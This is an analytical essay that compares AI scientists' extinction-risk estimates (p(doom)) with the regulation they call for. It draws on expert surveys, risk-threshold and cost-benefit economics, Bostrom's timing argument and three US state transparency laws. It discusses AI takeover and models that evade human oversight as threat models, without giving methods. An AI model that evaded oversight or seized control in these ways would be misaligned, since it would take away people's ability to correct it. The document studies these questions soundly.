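# Do AI scientists' policy demands match the extinction risk they state?

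## What does a scientist mean by a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction?

Some of the scientists who developed machine learning say publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being or permanently take control away from humanity. Many of them attach a probability to that outcome, commonly called p(doom). The term circulated among AI researchers and bloggers for years and reached the general press in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4. The same scientists ask governments for rules, ranging from a duty to publish safety plans to a ban on building certain systems. Whether those rules are as strong as the probabilities imply they should be depends partly on what the probabilities mean.

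Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known case. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google in 2023, and received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. On 26 December 2024 a BBC radio interviewer asked him whether his estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse, previously 10 percent, had changed. He said it had not really changed and gave 10 to 20 percent, according to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024), an Indonesian news report. He had already given that range in June 2024, although a fellow guest, the politician Sajid Javid, remarked that the number had gone up, and newspapers also reported a rise. That was in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, where he also gave a second number above 50 percent.

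### Hinton's two numbers

The figure above 50 percent was Hinton's independent impression, the probability he reached from his own reading of the evidence and arguments. The range of 10 to 20 percent was his all-things-considered estimate, which also takes into account the views of other informed people. Some of those people think the risk is far lower. LeCun has put it below 0.01 percent and, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported in September 2026, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If Hinton thinks that LeCun and other sceptics are roughly as likely to be right as he is, he has to move his estimate a long way towards theirs.

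There is a good argument for acting on the adjusted number, since anyone's reasoning may contain mistakes he cannot see. But when experts adjust towards one another, each published figure partly reflects the others, so someone who collects ten of them learns less than he would from ten independent estimates. The choice of number also affects whether Hinton's policy demands seem adequate. A rule that seems strong enough for a 10 percent risk may seem feeble to someone who believes, from his own reading of the evidence, that disaster is more likely than not.

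Both of his numbers are subjective probabilities, statements of how confident he is that something will happen, rather than measurements. An insurer who gives a driver a 5 percent chance of an accident this year has counted accidents among similar drivers, but nobody can count extinctions caused by AI. A p(doom) still has a definite meaning. Someone who sincerely says 10 percent should take the danger as seriously as a draw from a bag in which one ball in ten is fatal. When a forecaster makes many predictions, as in weather forecasting, other people can also check whether the events to which she gave 10 percent happened about a tenth of the time. Nobody can do that for human extinction, because it is a single event and would leave no one to do the checking.

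Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted by Axios. On the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026, he called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it sensibly, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. In a press conversation the following month, he placed himself between deniers, who say zero, and prophets of doom, who say 99 percent. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that conversation and describes his figure as one that statistics cannot really pin down. Hinton uses it to convey that extinction is a serious possibility, but also that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing. In November he expressed the same range as an 80 to 90 percent chance that humanity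 survives, according to Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*.

These remarks suggest that scientists use "10 or 20 percent" much like a verbal description, to mean that the risk is more than negligible but extinction is not almost certain. The difference between 10 and 20 percent should matter little. Some critics go further and argue that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy at all.

### Outcome, period and condition

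People who give the same figure may be describing different things. Some use "doom" to mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of control over society. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later became head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, published separate estimates for several outcomes. He gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI, about 20 percent that building such systems would cause human extinction, and about 20 percent that AI would take over. A journalist could therefore accurately quote him at either 20 or 50 percent. Extinction and takeover overlap, because an AI that seized control might also kill people, so together they account for 20 to 40 of the 50 points. The other 10 to 30 points must cover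 futures in which people survive and no AI takes over, but things have still gone permanently wrong.

The period also varies, sometimes for the same speaker. Reports of Hinton's radio interview, such as Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI*, applied his 10 to 20 percent to the next three decades. The Newsnight question was about a shorter period. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the presenter asked Hinton whether he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of that. In the exchange in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), she left out the period when she repeated his answer back to him, and he said yes.

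The yearly risk implied by a 10 percent chance of extinction depends on the period it covers. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over thirty years would be about 0.35 percent a year. Ten percent over ten years would be about 1 percent a year, roughly three times as high, and would add up to 27 percent over thirty years. The constant risk is only an assumption for this calculation. Hinton has not claimed it, and in most accounts the danger rises as systems become more capable.

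Yoshua Bengio, the director of the Mila institute in Montreal, is unusual in having explained his estimate. In July 2023 he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at "around, like, 20 per cent". His inputs included a 50 percent probability that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a probability of more than 50 percent that such AI, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these two gives at least 25 percent, so he must have lowered the total for some other reason, perhaps the chance that an attack on that scale would fail. His estimate covers deliberate misuse by people as well as AI acting on its own, and it is for catastrophe, which need not mean extinction.

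Bengio's first input also shows why conditions matter, because some estimates allow for the chance that nobody builds the dangerous technology in the period, while others assume that somebody does. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave an estimate of 50 percent if someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. He presented the figure as an expression of his own uncertainty. Someone who accepted Irving's 50 percent, thought superintelligence only 40 percent likely to arrive this century and saw no danger from weaker systems would give an overall estimate of 20 percent. That is the top of Hinton's range, so a person who says 20 percent and a person who says 50 percent may agree about how dangerous superintelligence would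 be.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a similar example in a February 2026 interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026). He saw a 75 percent chance that the AI investment bubble would burst because current capabilities would not earn enough to justify the spending. In the other 25 percent of cases, breakthroughs would give companies artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems more powerful than humans that no one knows how to control. For that case, he cited estimates of 10, 20, 25 and sometimes 50 percent for the chance of human extinction, which he attributed to people at the AI companies. Multiplying these estimates by 25 percent gives an overall risk of 2.5 to 12.5 percent from this wave of investment. The long-run risk on the same assumptions would be higher, because a burst bubble would delay AGI without ruling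 it out.

Scientists seldom say whether their estimate already assumes that governments will act, which is perhaps the most important condition for judging their policy demands. Hinton's comment that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing can be read two ways. His 10 to 20 percent may be the risk that remains if the world makes a reasonable effort, in which case the risk with no effort is higher. Or it may be his forecast given however much effort he actually expects. A scientist who says 10 percent because they expect strong regulation may be more alarmed than one who says 15 percent and expects none.

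### What AI researchers said in 2023

Individual figures come mostly from people who have chosen to speak about the danger. A survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023 gives a wider view of the profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year. About 15 percent of those contacted took part. Some respondents, chosen at random, were each shown one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause and the period.

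| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because many of the researchers gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones, which pulled the average up. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so it stays the same if the people at the top say 90 percent instead of 30, while the mean rises. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 15 and 60 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.6 percent, close to the results of the first question.

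The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean suits someone who wants to pool the group's opinions and has no reason to trust one respondent over another, although a few careless answers can distort it. Hinton's range was not unusual among his colleagues. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

The results also suggest that people may not hold such numbers firmly. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a higher median and mean. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the pattern suggests that describing a specific danger leads people to give higher estimates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such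 framing effects and cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. They also note that their respondents are experts in AI but are not known to have any special skill in forecasting.

The extinction figures had hardly changed since a similar survey in 2022, but the year by which respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. Since opinion on that question changed so quickly, opinion on extinction may also have changed since the survey.

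In a smaller survey from March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the first of the three questions to people attending a talk at Harvard University, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent band to the 60 to 80 percent band in about an hour. The result is weak evidence of what experts or the public believe, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study. We also cannot tell how much of the difference from the 2023 figures comes from the added condition. The survey does show that one evening's discussion can change people's estimates.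 Newcomers' estimates changed most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

### The Statement on AI Risk

Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures have also jointly expressed this concern, without giving a probability. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the danger of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories at its release included more than 100 professors of AI.

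David Krueger, the academic who proposed the format, wanted one sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. According to a short preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the sentence was meant to "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as reported by Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The Statement ranked the risk alongside nuclear war but asked for no particular law. A signatory could take that comparison to imply treaties and inspections, or a larger research budget. This helps explain why the heads of AI companies and some of their sharpest critics signed the same text.

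Most of the specific rules that scientists have since requested are of three kinds. A transparency rule requires developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or disclose test results, but gives no authority the power to stop a model. A licensing rule bars a company from training or releasing a model until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe enough. A prohibition makes it illegal to build a whole class of systems, either outright or until stated conditions are met. Hinton asked for a form of licensing in October 2026, when he called for regulation like that for new medicines, with an authority able to keep dangerous chatbots off the market.

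## What would a demand in proportion to that risk look like?

An authority that could keep dangerous chatbots off the market, as Hinton proposed, would be strict for the software industry, but it might still be too weak for a technology with a 10 to 20 percent chance of killing everyone. To judge whether a rule is in proportion to a risk, regulators of other dangerous technologies commonly use one of two standards. An acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm, usually per year, that a regulator will permit. Under a cost-benefit standard, the regulator compares the cost of a rule with the value of the harm that the rule prevents. The two standards can give very different answers for AI.

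### A limit on the yearly risk

Stuart Russell argues for a risk threshold based on nuclear power. In a late 2025 interview, which Whitworth reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he said that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". If the smaller multiple applies to the looser limit, these figures imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.1 percent, or roughly 10 percent over a century.

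Russell defended a similar limit in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He wanted confidence that the risk from AI was no worse than the background risk from natural hazards such as asteroids, and he thought people would accept something close to one in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

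The middle of Hinton's range is 15 percent, which leaves an 85 percent chance of survival. If that risk is spread over thirty years and is the same every year, the yearly chance of survival is about 0.9946, the thirtieth root of 0.85. The yearly risk is then about 0.54 percent, or one in 185, which is roughly 540,000 times a limit of one in 100 million. If most of the danger came in the single year when someone first built superintelligence, the risk in that year would be close to 15 percent, or about 15 million times the limit.

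The conclusion holds even if Russell's premises change a lot. His meltdown figure is an assumption, and a regulator might tolerate more risk. Suppose it allowed one meltdown in 10,000 years of operation, a thousand times his figure, and kept his ratio between meltdown and extinction. The extinction limit would then be at most one in 100,000 a year, and a yearly risk of 0.54 percent would still be 540 times too high. The conclusion also holds if the asteroid comparison is widened to all natural hazards. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), cites estimates that such hazards would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. A limit of one in 300,000 a year would roughly match that, and 0.54 percent is about 1,600 times as high.

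Russell's limit for extinction is also lenient. It is only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill about eight billion people. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people and the regulator wanted the same expected deaths a year from each hazard, the extinction limit would be about one in eight trillion a year.

Under a threshold of this kind, a company would have to show that the yearly risk was below the limit before building any system with a plausible route to causing extinction. Nobody can show that today, so the threshold would in effect prohibit those systems, and only those systems, until the science improved. Most partial measures would also fail to meet the limit. A policy that removed 99.9 percent of a 0.54 percent yearly risk would leave a risk about 540 times the limit. A transparency rule might help a regulator discover that a system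 was over the limit, but it would not give the regulator the power to stop it.

Disagreement about p(doom) matters much less under this standard than the public argument suggests. Even LeCun's upper bound of 0.01 percent, spread over thirty years, would be about one in 300,000 a year, more than 300 times Russell's limit. A regulator would have to be far more confident that AI is safe than LeCun's published figure implies before letting development go ahead.

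Such a strict limit is hard to check. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. Russell said in his testimony that it is very difficult to give a reliable percentage for AI, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, and he took this as a reason not to make them more capable. A critic could reply that a limit nobody can check is effectively a ban.

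Applying a nuclear risk threshold to AI is also a problem. A regulator who tolerates a small chance of a meltdown has already judged that the reactor's electricity is worth some risk and that there are other ways to make electricity. That judgement may not hold for a technology that might cure most diseases, and a threshold fixed in advance would not account for the difference.

### When a rule is worth its cost

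Under the cost-benefit standard, a rule is worth having if

risk reduction × value of what is saved > cost of the rule

Risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe. The formula doesn't include the total risk, which only limits how large the reduction can be. Governments should adopt a cheap rule at once if it could halve a p(doom) of 1 percent, but if p(doom) were 15 percent and nothing could change it, no rule would be worth any money on these grounds.

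The formula requires a dollar value for a human life. When US agencies decide whether a safety measure is worthwhile, they value an average American life at about $10 million or more. Economists derive such figures largely from choices about small risks. If each of 10,000 workers demands an extra $1,000 to accept a one in 10,000 chance of death, the group receives $10 million for one expected death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the $10 million figure to AI. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. Jones points out that the $100,000 pays for decades of remaining life, so people could spread the spending over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives.

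The valuation works less well as the risk grows. By the same multiplication, removing a 15 percent risk would be worth $1.5 million a person, or nearly eighteen years of GDP, which is more than people can pay. Each further sacrifice also hurts more than the last, since someone who has already given up holidays and a car must next give up heating. The price of a small risk therefore overstates what people would give to remove a large one. The valuation is too low in another respect, because it counts extinction as eight billion separate deaths and leaves out the generations who would never live. It is also based on an American price, and people in poorer countries have less to spend.

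Despite those reservations, the formula shows why a worthwhile rule may still be inadequate. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and all amounts are per person.

| Rule | Risk reduction | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.1 points | $10,000 | $100 | $9,900 |
| Strict | 1 point | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Very strict | 1.2 points | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

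The light rule returns a hundred times its cost, so it would be wrong to oppose it as too expensive. But moving from the light rule to the strict one costs another $19,900 a person and brings another $90,000 of safety, so a government that stopped at the light rule would forgo $70,100 a person. The very strict rule goes too far on these numbers, because its last 0.2 points are worth $20,000 and cost $40,000. A scientist who wants to show that a transparency rule is in proportion to the risk therefore has to compare it with the best rule available, as well as show that it is cheap and useful.

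### How much Jones would spend

Jones takes it as given that someone will develop advanced AI, and asks how much of its income a society should give up to make it safer. In his model, one person stands for everyone and divides income between consumption and risk reduction. The catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period that he sets at ten years in his main case. At the best division,

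share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01, which he considers a low guess, and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so society should spend at least about 1.8 percent of GDP.

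In Jones's fuller calculation, the risk is 1 percent without any spending. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent. When Jones drew the uncertain values at random many times, the best level of spending averaged above 8 percent. He also found cases in which society should spend nothing, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. None of the main results give weight to future generations.

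Jones starts from a risk of 1 percent, a tenth of the low end of Hinton's range. Putting 10 percent into the same equation and changing nothing else gives spending of roughly 40 percent of GDP a year. That is only a rough guide, because a 10 percent risk is far above the 0 to 2 percent range Jones used for his random draws. Still, it suggests that justified spending rises more slowly than risk. A risk ten times as high justifies about two and a half times the spending, because the most effective measures come first and the sacrifice becomes harder to bear.

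By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but 1 percent of American GDP alone is close to $300 billion a year. The spending in Jones's model can include lost economic output as well as research budgets. He introduces it with the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to fight a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. A rule that slowed AI and cost a few percent of GDP in lost growth would be a comparable sacrifice, provided it lowered the risk enough.

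### Whether to build the technology at all

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for rapid growth. He first supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. He says he made up the 1 percent. A planner who wants the best expected outcome for everyone then decides how long to run the AI.

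The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, however rich people already are. The planner then runs the AI for forty years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three chance of human extinction. At a coefficient of 2, the benefit of consumption has an upper limit, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 57 percent gain in consumption and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

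When Jones doubles the yearly risk to 2 percent, the planner never switches the AI on, even at a coefficient of 1. Jones values a year of life today at about six times a year's consumption. Using the AI is worthwhile only while that multiple is lower than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With a 1 percent risk, the ratio is 10, so the planner can use the AI until people become rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times a year's consumption. With a 2 percent risk, the ratio is 5, which is already below six.

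Jones then considers a single gamble, taken when society adopts the technology. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept. In the last two columns, consumption becomes infinite at once. Halved mortality means the ordinary death rate falls from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, halved mortality |
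|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For people with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much extinction risk they would accept, but longer life changes it a great deal. Preventing a death from cancer is the same kind of benefit as preventing one from AI, so its value does not shrink as people get richer. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent risk is too high if AI only makes people rich, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate.

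Two assumptions raise these limits. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this would lower the limits. He also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. A planner who would accept a 20 percent risk rather than give up AI for ever might still prefer to wait ten years and accept 5 percent.

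Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year, with humans still making the important decisions, to a world in which AI takes over those decisions and growth accelerates. If the AI's goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies immediately. In their preferred case, with risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent a year and AI-driven growth of 30 percent, the planner should let AI take over only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. That limit rises to about 45 percent if risk aversion is 1 and falls to around one in 87,000 if it is 2.

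They also ask what people would give up to make the new world safe. With a coefficient of 1, a planner facing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove that risk. Because the economy would be growing by 30 percent a year, the remaining eighth would equal everything people consume now after about seven years.

Almost every public estimate of p(doom) is above the 0.28 percent limit and would therefore be a reason not to build. With the same risk aversion and the same 30 percent growth, Jones's equation gives a limit of about 14 percent, in the middle of Hinton's range. Most of the difference comes from the value of life. Jones chose his value to fit the $10 million that government agencies use, which makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead fix the level of consumption at which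 life has no value. Their results are consistent with present consumption being about 47,000 times that level, which at a risk aversion of 1.5 makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption. That is far more than people pay to protect their own lives. It could be defended as a judgement about extinction, and Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity may reasonably fear extinction more than individuals fear death, because births can make up for individual deaths. But someone who accepts the agencies' figure should not cite 0.28 percent as the economic answer.

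### The case for accepting a large risk

The strongest argument from AI's benefits builds on the point about longer life. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is one of the best-known warnings about the danger, now argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell has compared the AI race to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom rejects that comparison and instead compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, but a patient who refuses surgery is still dying. Everyone else is also dying, over a few decades, and about 170,000 people die every day.

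His simplest calculation compares never launching superintelligence with launching it immediately. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

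(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The argument does not need such a spectacular gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be one in three, still well above Hinton's range.

Those figures show when a launch raises life expectancy, but not whether anyone should accept the gamble. At a risk of 97 percent, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, but only because a 3 percent chance of living for more than a millennium offsets a 97 percent chance of dying today. Most people would refuse. Bostrom also uses more complicated models that account for factors such as the falling value of extra years, and many high risks remain acceptable in those models too.

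Bostrom's treatment of delay is more relevant to policy, because few scientists ask that superintelligence never be built. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. If people have 40 years left on average, about one in 40 dies each year. At an extinction risk of 15 percent, waiting another year raises life expectancy only if it lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points. If safety research removed a fifth of the remaining risk each year, waiting would raise life expectancy for about two years, until the risk had fallen to around 10 percent. In Bostrom's own results, the best delay is also usually no more than a few years, and it is longer when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. When the risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

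For many settings he favours developing the technology quickly until companies could deploy it, then pausing briefly before they do. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. So even this argument supports some slowdown at Hinton's level of risk, if researchers use the time well. It supports an open-ended prohibition only in the extreme case.

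The result depends on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are alive now. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that judging the best timing overall would require including other important factors, and says he set aside the analysis that focuses on minimising existential risk. If future generations count equally, a ten-year delay means losing the people who die in that decade, whereas extinction means losing everyone who would ever have lived. Bostrom showed in 2003 that this view could justify very long delays. Jones found, however, that greater concern for the future lowers the acceptable risk when AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90 percent when AI also makes people live longer, because all those future people would benefit as well. This result assumes that society must either take the gamble now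 or do without longer lives for ever. If a safer version of AI could arrive later, most future people would get the benefit anyway.

The comparison with surgery has a further weakness. A patient decides about his own body, and a surgeon can tell him how earlier patients fared. A company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, many of whom are young, have children or do not want the treatment, and it has no earlier launches to learn from. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post on the same trade-off, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. An elderly executive who hopes for a cure for ageing may thus be willing to run a risk that his grandchildren would refuse. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, dismisses Bostrom's conclusion as accelerationism,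 a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That objection does not refute the arithmetic, which still leaves open who may take the gamble.

### Where the two standards disagree

Cost-benefit analysis and Russell's limit conflict most clearly over small risks with large benefits. Suppose an AI system had a one in a million chance of causing extinction each year. At $10 million a life, that risk is equivalent to each person losing $10 a year, so a cost-benefit regulator would allow the system if it were worth more than that to the average person. Russell would forbid it, because the risk is a hundred times his limit. A risk at his limit is equivalent to each person losing ten cents a year.

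A defender of the limit must therefore value humanity's survival at far more than the sum of individual lives. If AI were worth $10,000 a year to each person, refusing it because of a one in 100 million risk would imply a value of at least $1 trillion for every person alive, or 100,000 times the official figure. That value is not absurd for someone who thinks that 100,000 future people may depend on each person living today. But it is a strong moral commitment, and the comparison with nuclear power does not establish it.

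At the level of risk that Hinton describes, the two standards conflict less. The threshold rules out building superintelligence, and so does Jones's model if society is risk-averse and expects only greater wealth from AI. They give different results if AI would also greatly extend life. Even then, the cost-benefit standard favours delay as long as each further year reduces the risk enough to justify the deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

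The two standards also differ over partial success. Under the cost-benefit standard, a rule that cut p(doom) from 15 to 10 percent would be one of the most valuable laws ever passed, but under the threshold the remaining risk would be almost as unacceptable as before. A regulator with only a threshold cannot rank two rules that both leave the risk far above it. A regulator using the cost-benefit standard can rank them, but needs an estimate of how much risk each rule removes, and such estimates are harder to find than estimates of p(doom).

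A scientist who puts the extinction risk at 15 percent and asks only for a transparency rule may therefore be asking for too little, depending on the standard. The demand is too weak under Russell's threshold, whatever the rule achieves, because it gives nobody the power to keep an unsafe system from running. Under the cost-benefit standard, it is too weak only if licensing or prohibition would remove enough additional risk to justify the additional cost.

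## What can transparency rules, licensing and prohibition each do about the risk?

Licensing or prohibition can remove more risk than a transparency rule only if it lets a government do something that disclosure does not. Transparency rules are the easiest to examine because California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. Licensing and prohibition on grounds of extinction risk are still proposals, so anyone judging them has only the designs to examine.

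### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with no revenue would be exempt from those duties, however capable its model.

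A large developer must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which precautions it then takes, and how it stops outsiders stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who has them run the model. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without human supervision, or a model that evades control. Extinction fits that definition, but the developer's duties are the same whether its model might kill 51 people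 or everyone.

Most of the public duties begin when a large developer releases a new model to outsiders. It must then publish summaries of its risk assessment, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Training a model or using it inside the company does not trigger this duty. For internal use, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report serious incidents, and it may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger.

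The state can do fairly little with this information. Officials review the incident reports and publish an anonymised summary each year. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, hides an incident or makes misleading statements about risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The final text, which the New York State Senate publishes, also creates an oversight office that can write further reporting rules. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but this requirement falls short of licensing.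 The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the clause gives the office no authority to turn a company away because its model is dangerous. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day.

Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act were stricter. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped a third-party audit and lowered the fines. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such clause.

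In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement is in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier models, may have no financial interest in the developer, and can read the unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

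| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
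| Power to stop an unsafe model | No | No | No |

The figures for the Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The auditor reports on the company's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with its duties to write a plan, follow it and publish the required information. The auditor does not have to judge whether the plan makes the model safe enough, so a company whose plan openly accepted a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could pass as long as it followed the plan. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the audit as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them demonstrate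 that it works.

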